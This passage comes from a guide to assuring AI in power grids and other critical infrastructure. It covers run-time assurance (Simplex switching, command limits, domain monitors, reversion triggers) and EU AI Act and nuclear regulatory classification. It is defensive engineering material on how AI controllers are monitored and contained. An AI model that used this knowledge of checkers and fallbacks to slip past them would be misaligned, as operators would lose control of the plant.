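Before the display goes live, the company can test it on its own operators in a simulator, using recorded alarms with and without the explanation. For each alarm, the trainer asks operators whether it would still have sounded if the joint had been 20 °C cooler, how likely the alarm is to be real, and what they would do. The answers measure understanding, trust and action, respectively. The company should report the rates of correct action separately for real and false alarms, then weight them by how often each type occurs in operation. If the explanation makes operators accept more false alarms without catching more faults, the company should remove it from the main display.

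Training can make more use of detailed explanations, since nobody has to act within seconds. Trainees should diagnose the fault themselves before they see the AI's advice. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants estimate each price before seeing the model, those who could see its calculation corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Two of the controllers in Hurter and colleagues' study warned that trainees who use AI too early may copy its strategy before developing their own.

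Operators also need regular drills without the AI's help, some of them unannounced. The easiest version is to switch system B off. A harder one is to freeze its inputs so that the screen looks normal but the advice no longer reflects the grid. In a third, the system gives no warning while a fault develops. The trainer records how long the operators take to notice the problem, switch to the fallback and find the fault. If the time to find a fault rises from four minutes to nine and the equipment can withstand the fault for only ten, the operators need more practice without the AI. The company should run the first of these drills before it installs system B, because it can't measure later how well its operators worked before they had the AI.

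## Limiting what an AI component can do

A detector that might miss one fault in 17 can still be acceptable if its mistakes do little damage. Engineers can design the rest of the plant to limit that damage and base the safety claim on relays, fixed limits and other parts simple enough to test and understand. Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection so that no single failure causes harm.

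*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to limit a learned controller. The controller may propose any action, but a separate mechanism decides whether the action reaches the equipment. This is called run-time assurance because the checking happens while the plant is running. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to verify the mechanism again each time the controller changes, which makes the approach suitable for learned models.

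### Restricting the outputs

System B only gives advice, and the company can enforce this with a one-way link that copies measurements out of the control network and lets nothing back in. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer such arrangements partly because an attacker who takes over the AI's computer can't use it to reach the equipment. They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. But operators often follow wrong advice, which can still cause harm.

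If a model controls equipment, a few lines of conventional code can limit its commands. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman et al., 2026) describes a learned controller for the cooling valves in a hotel. The code lets a valve's opening change by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, so a faulty model would need about 50 minutes to open a closed valve fully. The limit has no learned parameters, so engineers can test it like an interlock, and it still holds after the model is retrained. The controller has run only in shadow operation, on 104 cooling units, so its effect on a real building is still unknown.

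### Independent protection and checkers

An independent protection system has its own sensors and disconnects equipment when a reading crosses a fixed limit, whatever the AI does. Suppose an AI controller causes a dangerous overload once a year and the protection fails to act one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the protection will fail to stop an overload about once in 1,000 years. Engineers can test the protection thoroughly enough to support the 1-in-1,000 failure rate, but they could not test the AI that thoroughly.

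A checker examines each command before it reaches the equipment. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI that controls the cooling in several Google data centres. Its commands must first satisfy constraints written by the operators, and the local control system then checks them against its own constraints. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes replacing a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one, and testing each new control policy on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the plant, before using it.

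Checking each command separately doesn't show whether the overall plan makes sense. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that safety checks on a vehicle's immediate movements were not enough when the higher-level instructions were faulty. Similarly, the company's language-model agent could draft a switching plan that keeps every step within limits but takes the wrong line out of service. A checker would catch this only if it also compared the plan with the maintenance request.

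### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A domain monitor checks whether current conditions resemble those in which the company tested the model. It has to catch unusual combinations as well as unusual readings. Suppose line current and air temperature usually rise together, with a correlation *ρ* of 0.9. If *x* and *y* are their distances from average in standard deviations, a common measure of how unusual the pair is, the Mahalanobis distance *d*, is given by

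*d*² = (*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

On a hot day with a high current, the temperature and current might both be 2 standard deviations above average, which gives *d* ≈ 2.1. On a freezing day with the same current, the temperature is 2 standard deviations below average and *d* ≈ 8.9. An alarm threshold of 4 would flag the freezing day, although both readings are within their usual ranges. If the readings follow a bell curve, the monitor would raise a false alarm for about three hours a year.

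For an anomaly detector, the company should apply this monitor only to background conditions, such as the weather, total load and which lines are in service. Real faults produce unusual readings, so a monitor that covered all 200 measurements could switch system B off just when a joint began to overheat.

Another option is to use the model's own uncertainty, for example by measuring how much several networks disagree. Gamble and Gao's system rejects actions in which it has low confidence. However, *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, notes that uncertainty estimates become less reliable when the data change, which is when an independent check is needed most. The company can use these estimates as an extra warning but not as its only domain monitor.

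### Deciding when to revert

The company needs one threshold for reverting to the fallback and another for returning to system B. Ali and colleagues' controller can take over only after at least five hours in shadow operation, and only if its predicted violation rate is below 40%. It loses control automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%. These limits on the violation rate would be far too lenient for a power line, but the gap between them stops control from switching back and forth when performance is close to a single threshold.

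Real faults are too rare to trigger the fallback for system B promptly. The company could replay a stored fault through the installed system every hour and revert to the fallback if no alarm sounds. This would detect a broken data link or a wrongly installed model, but not a gradual change in the grid. The company could also revert if false alarms rose from the usual 44 a month to more than 65.

The fallback might combine more frequent inspections with a fixed rule that triggers an alarm when a joint is more than 30 °C hotter than its neighbours. The rule should keep running while system B is in use so that, if the rule stops working, staff find out before they need it.

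### Simplex step by step

The Simplex architecture is the classic form of run-time assurance. It combines an untrusted controller that performs well, a simpler trusted controller, and a switch between them. At each step:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state of the plant after that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the trusted controller could still bring the plant to safety from there without crossing a limit.
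4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the trusted controller takes over.

Every accepted command therefore leaves the plant in a state from which the trusted controller can recover. If the plant starts in such a state, it stays in one, however bad the proposed commands are. This guarantee holds only if the predictions are correct and the trusted controller works.

The switch has to act well before the plant reaches its limit. Suppose an AI controller drives a train at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards the end of a track, and the brakes can slow it by 1 m/s². The stopping distance is

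*v*² ÷ 2*a* = 20² ÷ 2 = 200 metres

Switching at 200 metres would be too late. If the monitor checks once a second and the brakes take two seconds to respond, the AI could keep accelerating the train for three seconds. At 0.5 m/s², the train would cover 62 metres in that time and reach 21.5 m/s, and it would then need another 231 metres to stop. The switch must therefore happen at least 293 metres from the end. If it happened at 200 metres, the train would hit the end of the track at about 49 km/h.

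On wet rails, where the braking rate might be only 0.7 m/s², the required distance grows to 392 metres. The engineers therefore have to justify the lowest braking rate they assume, and a reviewer should look for that figure first.

Designers also have to decide when the untrusted controller gets control back. Returning it as soon as the plant is safe can make the system switch repeatedly between controllers, which wears out equipment. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, in which the trusted controller stays in control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's approval.

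### Results from aircraft and cooling plants

The best-known fielded example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter jets from their pilots' mistakes. It constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over and performs the manoeuvre. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

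Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. The untrusted controller in these cases is a person, but the monitor works the same way when software is flying.

The system's designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions with the ground. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In tests, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from these tests that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

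Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother design on a modified F-16. It blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit, instead of switching abruptly between them. In September 2024 it passed all 14 tests over five flights, even when the pilot tried to break the limits. The measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft took time to respond to commands. Engineers therefore have to set command limits somewhat below the limits of the equipment. The tests used a human pilot, so they did not include the commands a faulty AI might give.

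AI has controlled real cooling plants under similar restrictions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites, compared with the existing rule-based controller. The AI set targets for the existing control system, which checked each one and could change it. Limits on the AI's commands always held, but limits on the resulting temperatures and flows held only if the AI's predictions were right. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), each test lasted about three months, and the rule-based controller took over if no safe action remained.

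Such systems are still uncommon. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists a few others, including one used at four coal-fired power plants in China. According to *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), learned controllers are rare in industrial processes because there is no way to certify them.

### Applying the measures to system B

| Measure | What the company does |
|---|---|
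| Advice without control | Sends measurements to system B through a one-way link |
| Output limit | Lets system B recommend disconnecting only one line at a time |
| Independent protection | Keeps its relays and adds temperature alarms with their own sensors |
| Checker | Calculates where the power would flow if the operator followed the advice |
| Domain monitor | Compares weather, load and lines in service with tested conditions |
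| Reversion | Switches to the fixed temperature rule if a replayed fault raises no alarm |

These measures work well against bad advice. Suppose lines 7 and 8 run side by side, each carrying 190 megawatts with a limit of 340. Disconnecting line 7 would put 380 megawatts on line 8. The checker can calculate this from the laws of physics without knowing why system B raised the alarm, and change the advice to "reduce the load, then disconnect line 7".

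A missed fault is harder to contain, because there is no output to limit or check. The company needs a second way to detect faults. With an upper bound of 5.8%, system B could miss about three faults a year. If the separate temperature alarms caught 80% of those, about 0.6 a year would remain undetected. But the faults system B misses may be ones that produce little heat, which the alarms would also miss. The company therefore has to measure the alarms' detection rate on the faults system B misses, not on all faults. The relays would still cut off any short circuit that followed, but only after the joint had failed.

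### Where containment fails

Unlike a train, which can stop, some plants have no state in which they can safely wait. If a power line overheats during a heatwave while every neighbouring line is at capacity, leaving it in service risks a fire and disconnecting it risks a wider blackout. Design documents often obscure this problem by listing the fallback as "operator takes control". A design reviewer should ask what the operator would do in the most heavily loaded hour of the year, and how long the plant could remain in the resulting state.

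Protection can also fail if it shares sensors with the AI. The protection described earlier lets one overload through in 1,000 years. If one overload in 20 is caused by a faulty sensor that the protection also relies on, an overload gets through about once in 20 years. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that extra copies of the same system remain vulnerable to shared faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the risk. A reviewer can list every sensor, power supply and data link that the AI and its protection each depend on, and should require an explanation for anything on both lists.

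Limits can be so tight that the AI is no longer worth having. Gamble and Gao's team restricted their system to a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. If an AI saves 13% of energy while in control but the switch gives control to the old system 60% of the time, the overall saving is 5.2%. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that a fixed safe region is quick to check but tends to be too restrictive for complicated plants. A supplier's benefit figures should therefore come from trials with all the limits switched on. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would do the job, because the assurance system adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers.

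An AI that cuts costs may do so by using up safety margins. Suppose lines 7 and 8 can each carry 340 megawatts and are carrying 150. If one is lost, the other can take the full 300. If an AI raises the load to 190 each, both lines stay below their limit and no limit on the AI's output is triggered, but the loss of either line now overloads the other. The protection also has to act more often, so its failures matter more. If overloads rise from one a year to 20, protection that fails one time in 1,000 will miss one about every 50 years instead of every 1,000. To spot this, a reviewer needs to compare the plant's margins with and without the AI, including after the loss of a line. A safety case that still assumes the old number of overloads is a warning sign.

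The last problem arises when many sites use the same model. *GURU* reports that in nuclear plants' digital control systems, the main concern about simultaneous failures is software faults shared by identical copies, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Suppose 20 power plants each have an AI controller that fails 1% of the time, taking the plant offline, and the grid can cope with losing two plants at once. If the failures are independent, more than two plants are offline about 0.1% of the time, but if all 20 controllers fail under the same conditions, all 20 plants are offline 1% of the time.

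Fallbacks can cause the same problem. If each of the 20 plants responds to unfamiliar weather by cutting its output by 50 megawatts, the grid loses 1,000 megawatts at once, even though every plant has followed its safety procedure. A review of one plant won't reveal this unless the reviewer asks who else uses the model and what happens if they all revert together. The regulator can find out more easily by keeping a register of which model and version each site uses. It can also require operators to install updates at different times, so that a faulty version shows up at one site before it reaches the rest.

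## Finding which general rules apply in the European Union and the United States

A transmission company has good engineering reasons to test system B, limit what it can do and keep records of its advice. Whether the law also requires this depends on where the company operates. The European Union has a general law, the AI Act, which will impose detailed duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The United States has no federal equivalent, so a company there first has to separate the few binding rules from a much larger body of guidance. In both places, the regulators of nuclear power, aviation and electricity also have their own rules.

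The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended articles with the changes marked.

### Three questions for classifying a system in the EU

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk. One entry covers safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic systems, or electricity, gas, heating and water supplies. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission reads this entry. Its reading comes down to three questions:

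1. Is the AI system a safety component?
2. Is it meant for one of the listed kinds of infrastructure?
3. Has an EU country designated the user as a critical entity?

A system is high-risk under this entry only if all three answers are yes. The provider has to determine whether it is before selling the system or putting it into service. In EU law, the provider is the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the party that uses it. A company that builds system B for its own use is both.

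Under the amended Act, an AI system can be a safety component because its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or because its failure would endanger them. A system used only for non-safety purposes such as convenience or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The draft guidelines are narrower for infrastructure and include only systems that directly protect its physical integrity, for example by detecting a dangerous condition, finding a worn part that could cause harm if not replaced, or triggering a safe stop. They exclude tools used solely for cybersecurity. The assessor should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm anyway.

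This leaves a gap, because a system with no protective function can still be dangerous when it fails. For example, the draft would seem to exclude a learned controller that adjusts the pumps in a waterworks to save energy, but the Act includes it if a failure would endanger people's health. The draft predates the final wording of the amendment, and the Act prevails where the two differ. In its guidance on regulated products, the Commission does accept that dangerous failure is enough, even without a protective function. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) cites the Commission's example of software that operates lift doors.

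The second question is usually easy to answer. Electricity supply includes generation, transmission, distribution and storage. It does not include nuclear energy production, but it may include the ordinary electrical parts of a nuclear plant. Railways and aviation are not on the list either, but their AI systems can be high-risk through a separate route for products subject to EU safety legislation.

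The third question refers to the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, under which each EU country identifies the organisations that provide its essential services. If only one of two neighbouring grid companies is designated, the same detector is high-risk at that company but not at the other, even though a missed fault could start a fire at either. A supplier may not know which customers are designated, but the European Commission points out that a customer can require compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchase contract without revealing its status.

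Annex III does not mention designation. The Commission infers the condition from the Act's definition of critical infrastructure, which refers to the directive. A company that relies on not being designated is therefore relying on the Commission's interpretation, which the EU's Court of Justice could reject.

### Examples inside and outside the category

The draft's examples show how small the difference can be between a system that is high-risk and one that is not.

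| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown | Warns the control room of likely outages, as one precaution among several |
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Analyses traffic flow without triggering any change |
| Digital | Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts the load on a network |

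Predictive maintenance may or may not count as a safety function. The draft's list of safety functions includes detecting maintenance needs that could directly lead to harm if ignored. But its examples exclude maintenance tools for roads and gas pipelines, because other safeguards keep working without them. A company that wants to exclude such a tool therefore needs evidence that those safeguards are independent of it. If a pipeline's shut-off valves rely on the same pressure sensors as the AI, the case for excluding it is much weaker.

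### Classifying systems A and B

System A, the demand forecaster, is almost certainly outside the category. The draft excludes a system that forecasts energy demand to optimise a grid if other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalance, even when their errors could affect grid stability, on the grounds that there is no direct link between the forecast and any harm. System A could fall inside the category if the company connected it to software that automatically cuts off customers whenever the forecast shows a shortage.

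System B is harder to classify because it resembles both a high-risk example and an excluded one. Like the anomaly detector in the table, it supports decisions about shutting equipment down. But it also resembles the outage-warning system, which the draft excludes because that system only gives the operator more options and is not essential for safe operation. The draft adds that a false warning would not cause an outage.

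That reasoning doesn't work for system B. Its false alarms can do harm, since disconnecting a healthy line may overload neighbouring ones. The draft's example also doesn't consider missed incidents, and a fault that system B misses can start a fire. The company's relays act too late to save the joint. If the company inspects its lines less often because it relies on system B, the system's failure helps create the danger from a missed fault.

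The company also cannot avoid high-risk status by pointing out that an operator makes the final decision. The general part of the draft rejects that argument, although two of its electricity examples are excluded from high-risk status partly because a person checks the output. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects equipment does more than such a task. A recommendation to disconnect a line is also meant to influence the operator's decision.

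A designated company should therefore treat system B as high-risk. If this turns out to be unnecessary, most of the extra work will still have been useful for safety. If the company wrongly treats the system as exempt, it will be operating without legally required evidence.

The company's language-model agent needs to be classified separately. An agent that only searches procedures is probably not high-risk. But a company that gives a general-purpose model a high-risk purpose, such as deciding when to shut down a line, can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. According to the European Commission, a supplier can't avoid those duties through a clause in its terms of service if its advertising promotes the high-risk use.

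These classifications could still change. The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. It has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). There was no sign of an adopted version by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, but authorities are likely to start from them, so a company that reaches a different conclusion should record its reasons.

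### What high-risk status requires

Articles 9 to 15 set out what a high-risk system and its documentation must include. A careful company would do most of what they require anyway.

| Subject | What the Act requires | How the company could apply it to system B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and test against thresholds set in advance | Choose a maximum miss rate before testing |
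| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and identify gaps | List the kinds of fault missing from its 250 records |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Show compliance before the system enters service, and keep the file up to date | Link each test result to the installed version |
| Logs (Article 12) | Record relevant events automatically throughout the system's life | Store inputs, scores, alarms and model versions |
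| Instructions (Article 13) | State the purpose, accuracy and known limits | Describe the tested conditions and the share of alarms that were real |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let operators switch to the fixed temperature rule |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Reach appropriate levels, declare the accuracy and resist manipulation | Report misses and false alarms, and search for adversarial inputs |

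The Act sets no maximum failure rate. Article 9 calls for "probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose but lets the provider choose them. System B, whose miss rate has an upper bound of 5.8%, would fail if the provider required a bound below 5% but pass if it required one below 10%. A reviewer should therefore ask when and why the provider set the threshold, and whether it applies to the upper bound or only to the observed rate.

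The accuracy figure can also mislead. System B can be right in 99.9% of its assessments even though only 9% of its alarms are real. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. Article 15 requires the provider to declare its accuracy metrics and results, but the provider can still choose metrics that make the system look better than it is. The company should ask for the miss rate and the share of alarms that are real.

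The requirement to keep logs is also looser than an investigator would want. The Act lists what the logs of some biometric systems must contain, but it has no such list for infrastructure. Companies must keep logs for a suitable period of at least six months, though an investigation may well need older ones. They don't need to delete logs early to save space, since a year of system B's readings comes to only about 210 megabytes if each of its 200 measurements takes up two bytes. The technical documentation has to remain available for ten years.

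### Duties of the company that uses the system

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The company must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it introduces the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The company therefore needs a fallback that its staff can use immediately.

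The deployer must report a serious incident immediately. The provider must then report it to the authorities, normally within 15 days, but within two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. It is debatable whether a serious blackout is "irreversible" if the company restores power the same evening. Providers that already report under equivalent EU rules have a narrower duty.

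After an incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. An engineer who retrained system B the next morning and overwrote the old weights could break this rule. The company should save the old version before retraining, whatever the reporting deadline.

The market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can obtain the full documentation and all the data used for training and testing. They can get the source code only if they need it to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. For a neural network, the data and the weights are likely to be more useful than the code, which mostly describes a series of multiplications.

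### What "sufficiently transparent" means

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Publishing documents about the system is not enough, because an operator has to be able to tell what an alarm means, when not to rely on it and what to do next. A screen that shows only "Disconnect line 7" would fail this requirement if the instructions didn't mention that most alarms are false.

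The article does not require an interpretable model or a reason for every output. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". Article 14 refers to available interpretation tools but does not require the provider to supply a particular one. A provider could therefore comply without SHAP values or any other post hoc explanation if operators can interpret the alarms from past results, tested conditions and a few readings.

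The Act links interpretation to appropriate use, and an operator can often use an alarm well without knowing its cause, by checking a separate instrument. A strict authority might object that nobody can interpret an alarm without knowing its cause. However, the European Commission's *AI Act* page acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. Requiring a complete explanation would rule out most neural networks, and nothing in the high-risk rules suggests such a broad ban. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on these requirements, which may settle the point.

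In the meantime, the company can test whether its operators can interpret the output. It can give them the instructions and a set of past alarms, then ask how likely each alarm is to be real and whether the system was working within its tested conditions. Wrong answers are evidence that the display or the instructions need to change, even if the instructions contain every item on the Act's list.

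### Why the right to an explanation does not apply

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that deployers make about them using high-risk systems, but it excludes the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

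A household that loses power because an operator followed system B's advice therefore can't use Article 86 to demand an explanation, although a job applicant whom the same company rejected with the help of a high-risk recruitment system could. The difference makes some sense, because a recruitment system assesses a particular person and system B assesses a power line. But it means the Act's explainability duties for infrastructure serve the operator and the authorities, not the customers.

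Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies and private companies that provide public services, to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. This would cover many utilities, but the article also excludes systems used in critical infrastructure, so a utility doesn't have to prepare the assessment for those systems or send its results to the authorities. The provider still has to consider risks to fundamental rights under Article 9.

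### Dates, existing systems and missing standards

None of the high-risk duties for infrastructure apply yet. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI safety components in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) warns that the delay gives companies more time but does not much reduce the work. Companies still have a general duty to support AI literacy among staff who work with AI.

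The high-risk rules apply to systems already in use before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The draft guidelines put the cut-off at 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act, while McCann FitzGerald puts it at 2 December 2027, in line with the postponed start. Both documents predate the final amendment, so a company that installs system B in early 2027 should check the current wording of Article 111.

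The exemption may not last long for a learned model. System B will need retraining as the grid changes, and it isn't obvious when retraining counts as a significant change in design. Fitting the same network to another year of data looks minor, but adding 50 sensors or letting the system disconnect lines by itself does not. A company may also put off a useful improvement to keep its exemption. A regulator could discourage this by asking for the drift measurements of exempt systems.

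Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would make words such as "appropriate" measurable. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal), authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025. According to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as of October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A quality-management standard can help a company organise its testing, but it doesn't specify how many faults system B may miss.

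### Binding law and advice in the United States

In the United States, no general federal law sorts infrastructure AI into risk classes or gives its operators duties like those in the AI Act. The binding federal requirements come mainly from sector regulators. The company can check whether a document is binding by looking for a party that has to comply and an authority that can enforce the duty. Many federal publications on AI have neither. Agencies now also use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, so a search for new rules has to include both terms.

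NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced on 7 April that NIST is working on a version of the framework, called a profile, for critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to point operators to suitable risk management practices and help them tell suppliers what they need. The note sets no test thresholds and imposes no duties. A company that wants to use the profile should check whether NIST has published a draft since then.

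Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements. If the profile keeps this list, it will have to define the terms carefully. System B is already deterministic, but a deterministic system can still miss many faults. Other examples in the note are closer to what the company needs, such as monitoring for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified the system, and simple fail-safe controllers for autonomous machines.

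The guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published in December 2025 is also advice, although agencies from seven countries wrote it, including the FBI and the German and British cyber security authorities. It recommends first asking whether an established technology would be enough. In a fictional example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and sets its conditions in advance. One condition is that false alarms must be rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them. The company could apply the same condition to system B, which raises about ten false alarms for every real one.

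The agencies also suggest that operators request clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions. A supplier can document this exactly for an additive model, but if the AI is a neural network or a language model, operators should also ask for evidence that the explanations are faithful.

The company's purchase agreement can make parts of NIST's advisory framework binding on the supplier, even though no law requires the supplier to follow them. The agreement should name those parts, because a general promise to "follow NIST" would be hard to check.

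State law can also give a voluntary framework some legal force. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires companies that let AI control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework such as NIST's. System B only gives advice, so it probably falls outside this duty, while a learned controller that operates switches would much more clearly be covered. The duty does not include explaining individual outputs.

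A company that operates in several states has to check each state's rules. For example, the twice-yearly AI reports that New York's regulator wants from utilities may have to include systems that control nothing. An inventory of every AI system, with its purpose, its version and whether it can act on equipment, would help the company answer the states' questions. The company could use the same inventory to classify its systems in the EU.

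## Meeting what nuclear, aviation, power and financial regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act lets a provider choose its own limit on system B's miss rate, and no general US law sets one. A sector regulator can go further by withholding a licence or certificate until the evidence satisfies it. Most of what these regulators have published about AI is still advice or a draft, but their older safety rules are binding and still apply when a company uses a neural network.

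### How nuclear regulators sort AI systems

Nuclear operators must show their regulator that they have their plant's risks under control. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), discusses how AI might fit into that duty. The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and one regulator may refuse a system that another has accepted. But applicants can use the paper to predict what a reviewer will ask.

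The regulators sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and by how much the AI does without a person.

| | A person decides with the AI's help | The AI decides, under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region one | Region two |
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three | Region four |

Developers may have more freedom in region one. In region three, which includes tools that help engineers design or maintain safety systems, someone can verify the output before anyone acts on it, so the plant needs a robust way to verify it. In region four, verification would take too long, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it fails.

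Whether a system falls in region three or region four depends partly on how much time operators have to check its output. In a nuclear plant, a detector like system B would be in region three as long as operators had time to check its alarms, but effectively in region four during an alarm flood. An applicant who claims region three should therefore measure how long the check takes under the worst conditions expected at the plant.

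A system can also affect safety indirectly, without being connected to the reactor. In the regulators' example, an AI analyses data from a plant's turbines and recommends dropping some of their maintenance. Less maintenance could cause more unplanned turbine shutdowns, which shut down the reactor and require its protection system to act. If these shutdowns rose from one a year to three, the protection system would have three times as many chances to fail.

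### Relying on the architecture

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC believe that testing alone cannot give significant assurance of an AI system's safety, because most such systems are too complex. They also say that no method exists for quantifying an AI component's probability of failure, and that nobody can yet trace transparently how an AI system's output follows from its inputs. This last claim is too broad, because their paper defines AI as technologies that learn from data, which would include additive models and small decision trees that a person can follow exactly. An applicant with such a model has good reason to ask for a separate assessment.

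For other models, the regulators suggest relying on the architecture, meaning how the AI interacts with the rest of the plant. If conventional equipment keeps the AI's outputs within a safe range, the safety case can depend on that equipment.

Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once a year, and an independent protection system fails to stop it one time in 10,000. An accident then happens about once in 10,000 years. An applicant might want credit for a detector that catches most faults earlier. With a miss rate of 5.8%, the figure would improve to

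1 ÷ (0.058 × 0.0001) ≈ 172,000 years

But this assumes that the test faults represent future ones and that the detector and the protection fail independently. It is safer to leave the detector out and show that 10,000 years is enough. The detector may still make the plant safer, but the safety case would hold even if the detector caught nothing. The applicant also has to show that the AI doesn't make dangerous faults more frequent.

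Existing nuclear standards predate this kind of AI, so the regulators propose a gap analysis. For an AI adviser in a reactor control room, the operator would collect the standards on control rooms, software safety and the classification of safety functions, and identify the parts that don't fit the AI. For example, the operator can trace the display software to written requirements, but not the network's weights. The operator would then propose a measure for each gap, such as a conventional limit on the output. The regulators don't expect agreed AI standards for the nuclear industry in the near future.

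A plant needs to take similar care when it reuses a model. The paper's example is a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building. If the plant moves it to a room with safety equipment, the lighting, the layout and the consequences of a missed fire may differ, so the old test results may not apply.

When an AI can't be fully explained, whether its use can be justified depends on the consequences of failure. The regulators accept that some uses may be very hard to justify. Others may be acceptable because the AI removes a larger risk than it adds. For instance, workers handle radioactive material through gloves fixed into a sealed box. An AI that did the handling would reduce their radiation dose, and the risk of it damaging the box might be negligible in comparison.

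People also need to be able to tell when the AI has failed. Reactor operators can memorise conventional logic circuits and readily recognise when one misbehaves, but they can't do this with a neural network. The three regulators therefore suggest that developers decide how staff will monitor the AI, how control passes to a person and when it returns to the AI.

### The RegLab exercise

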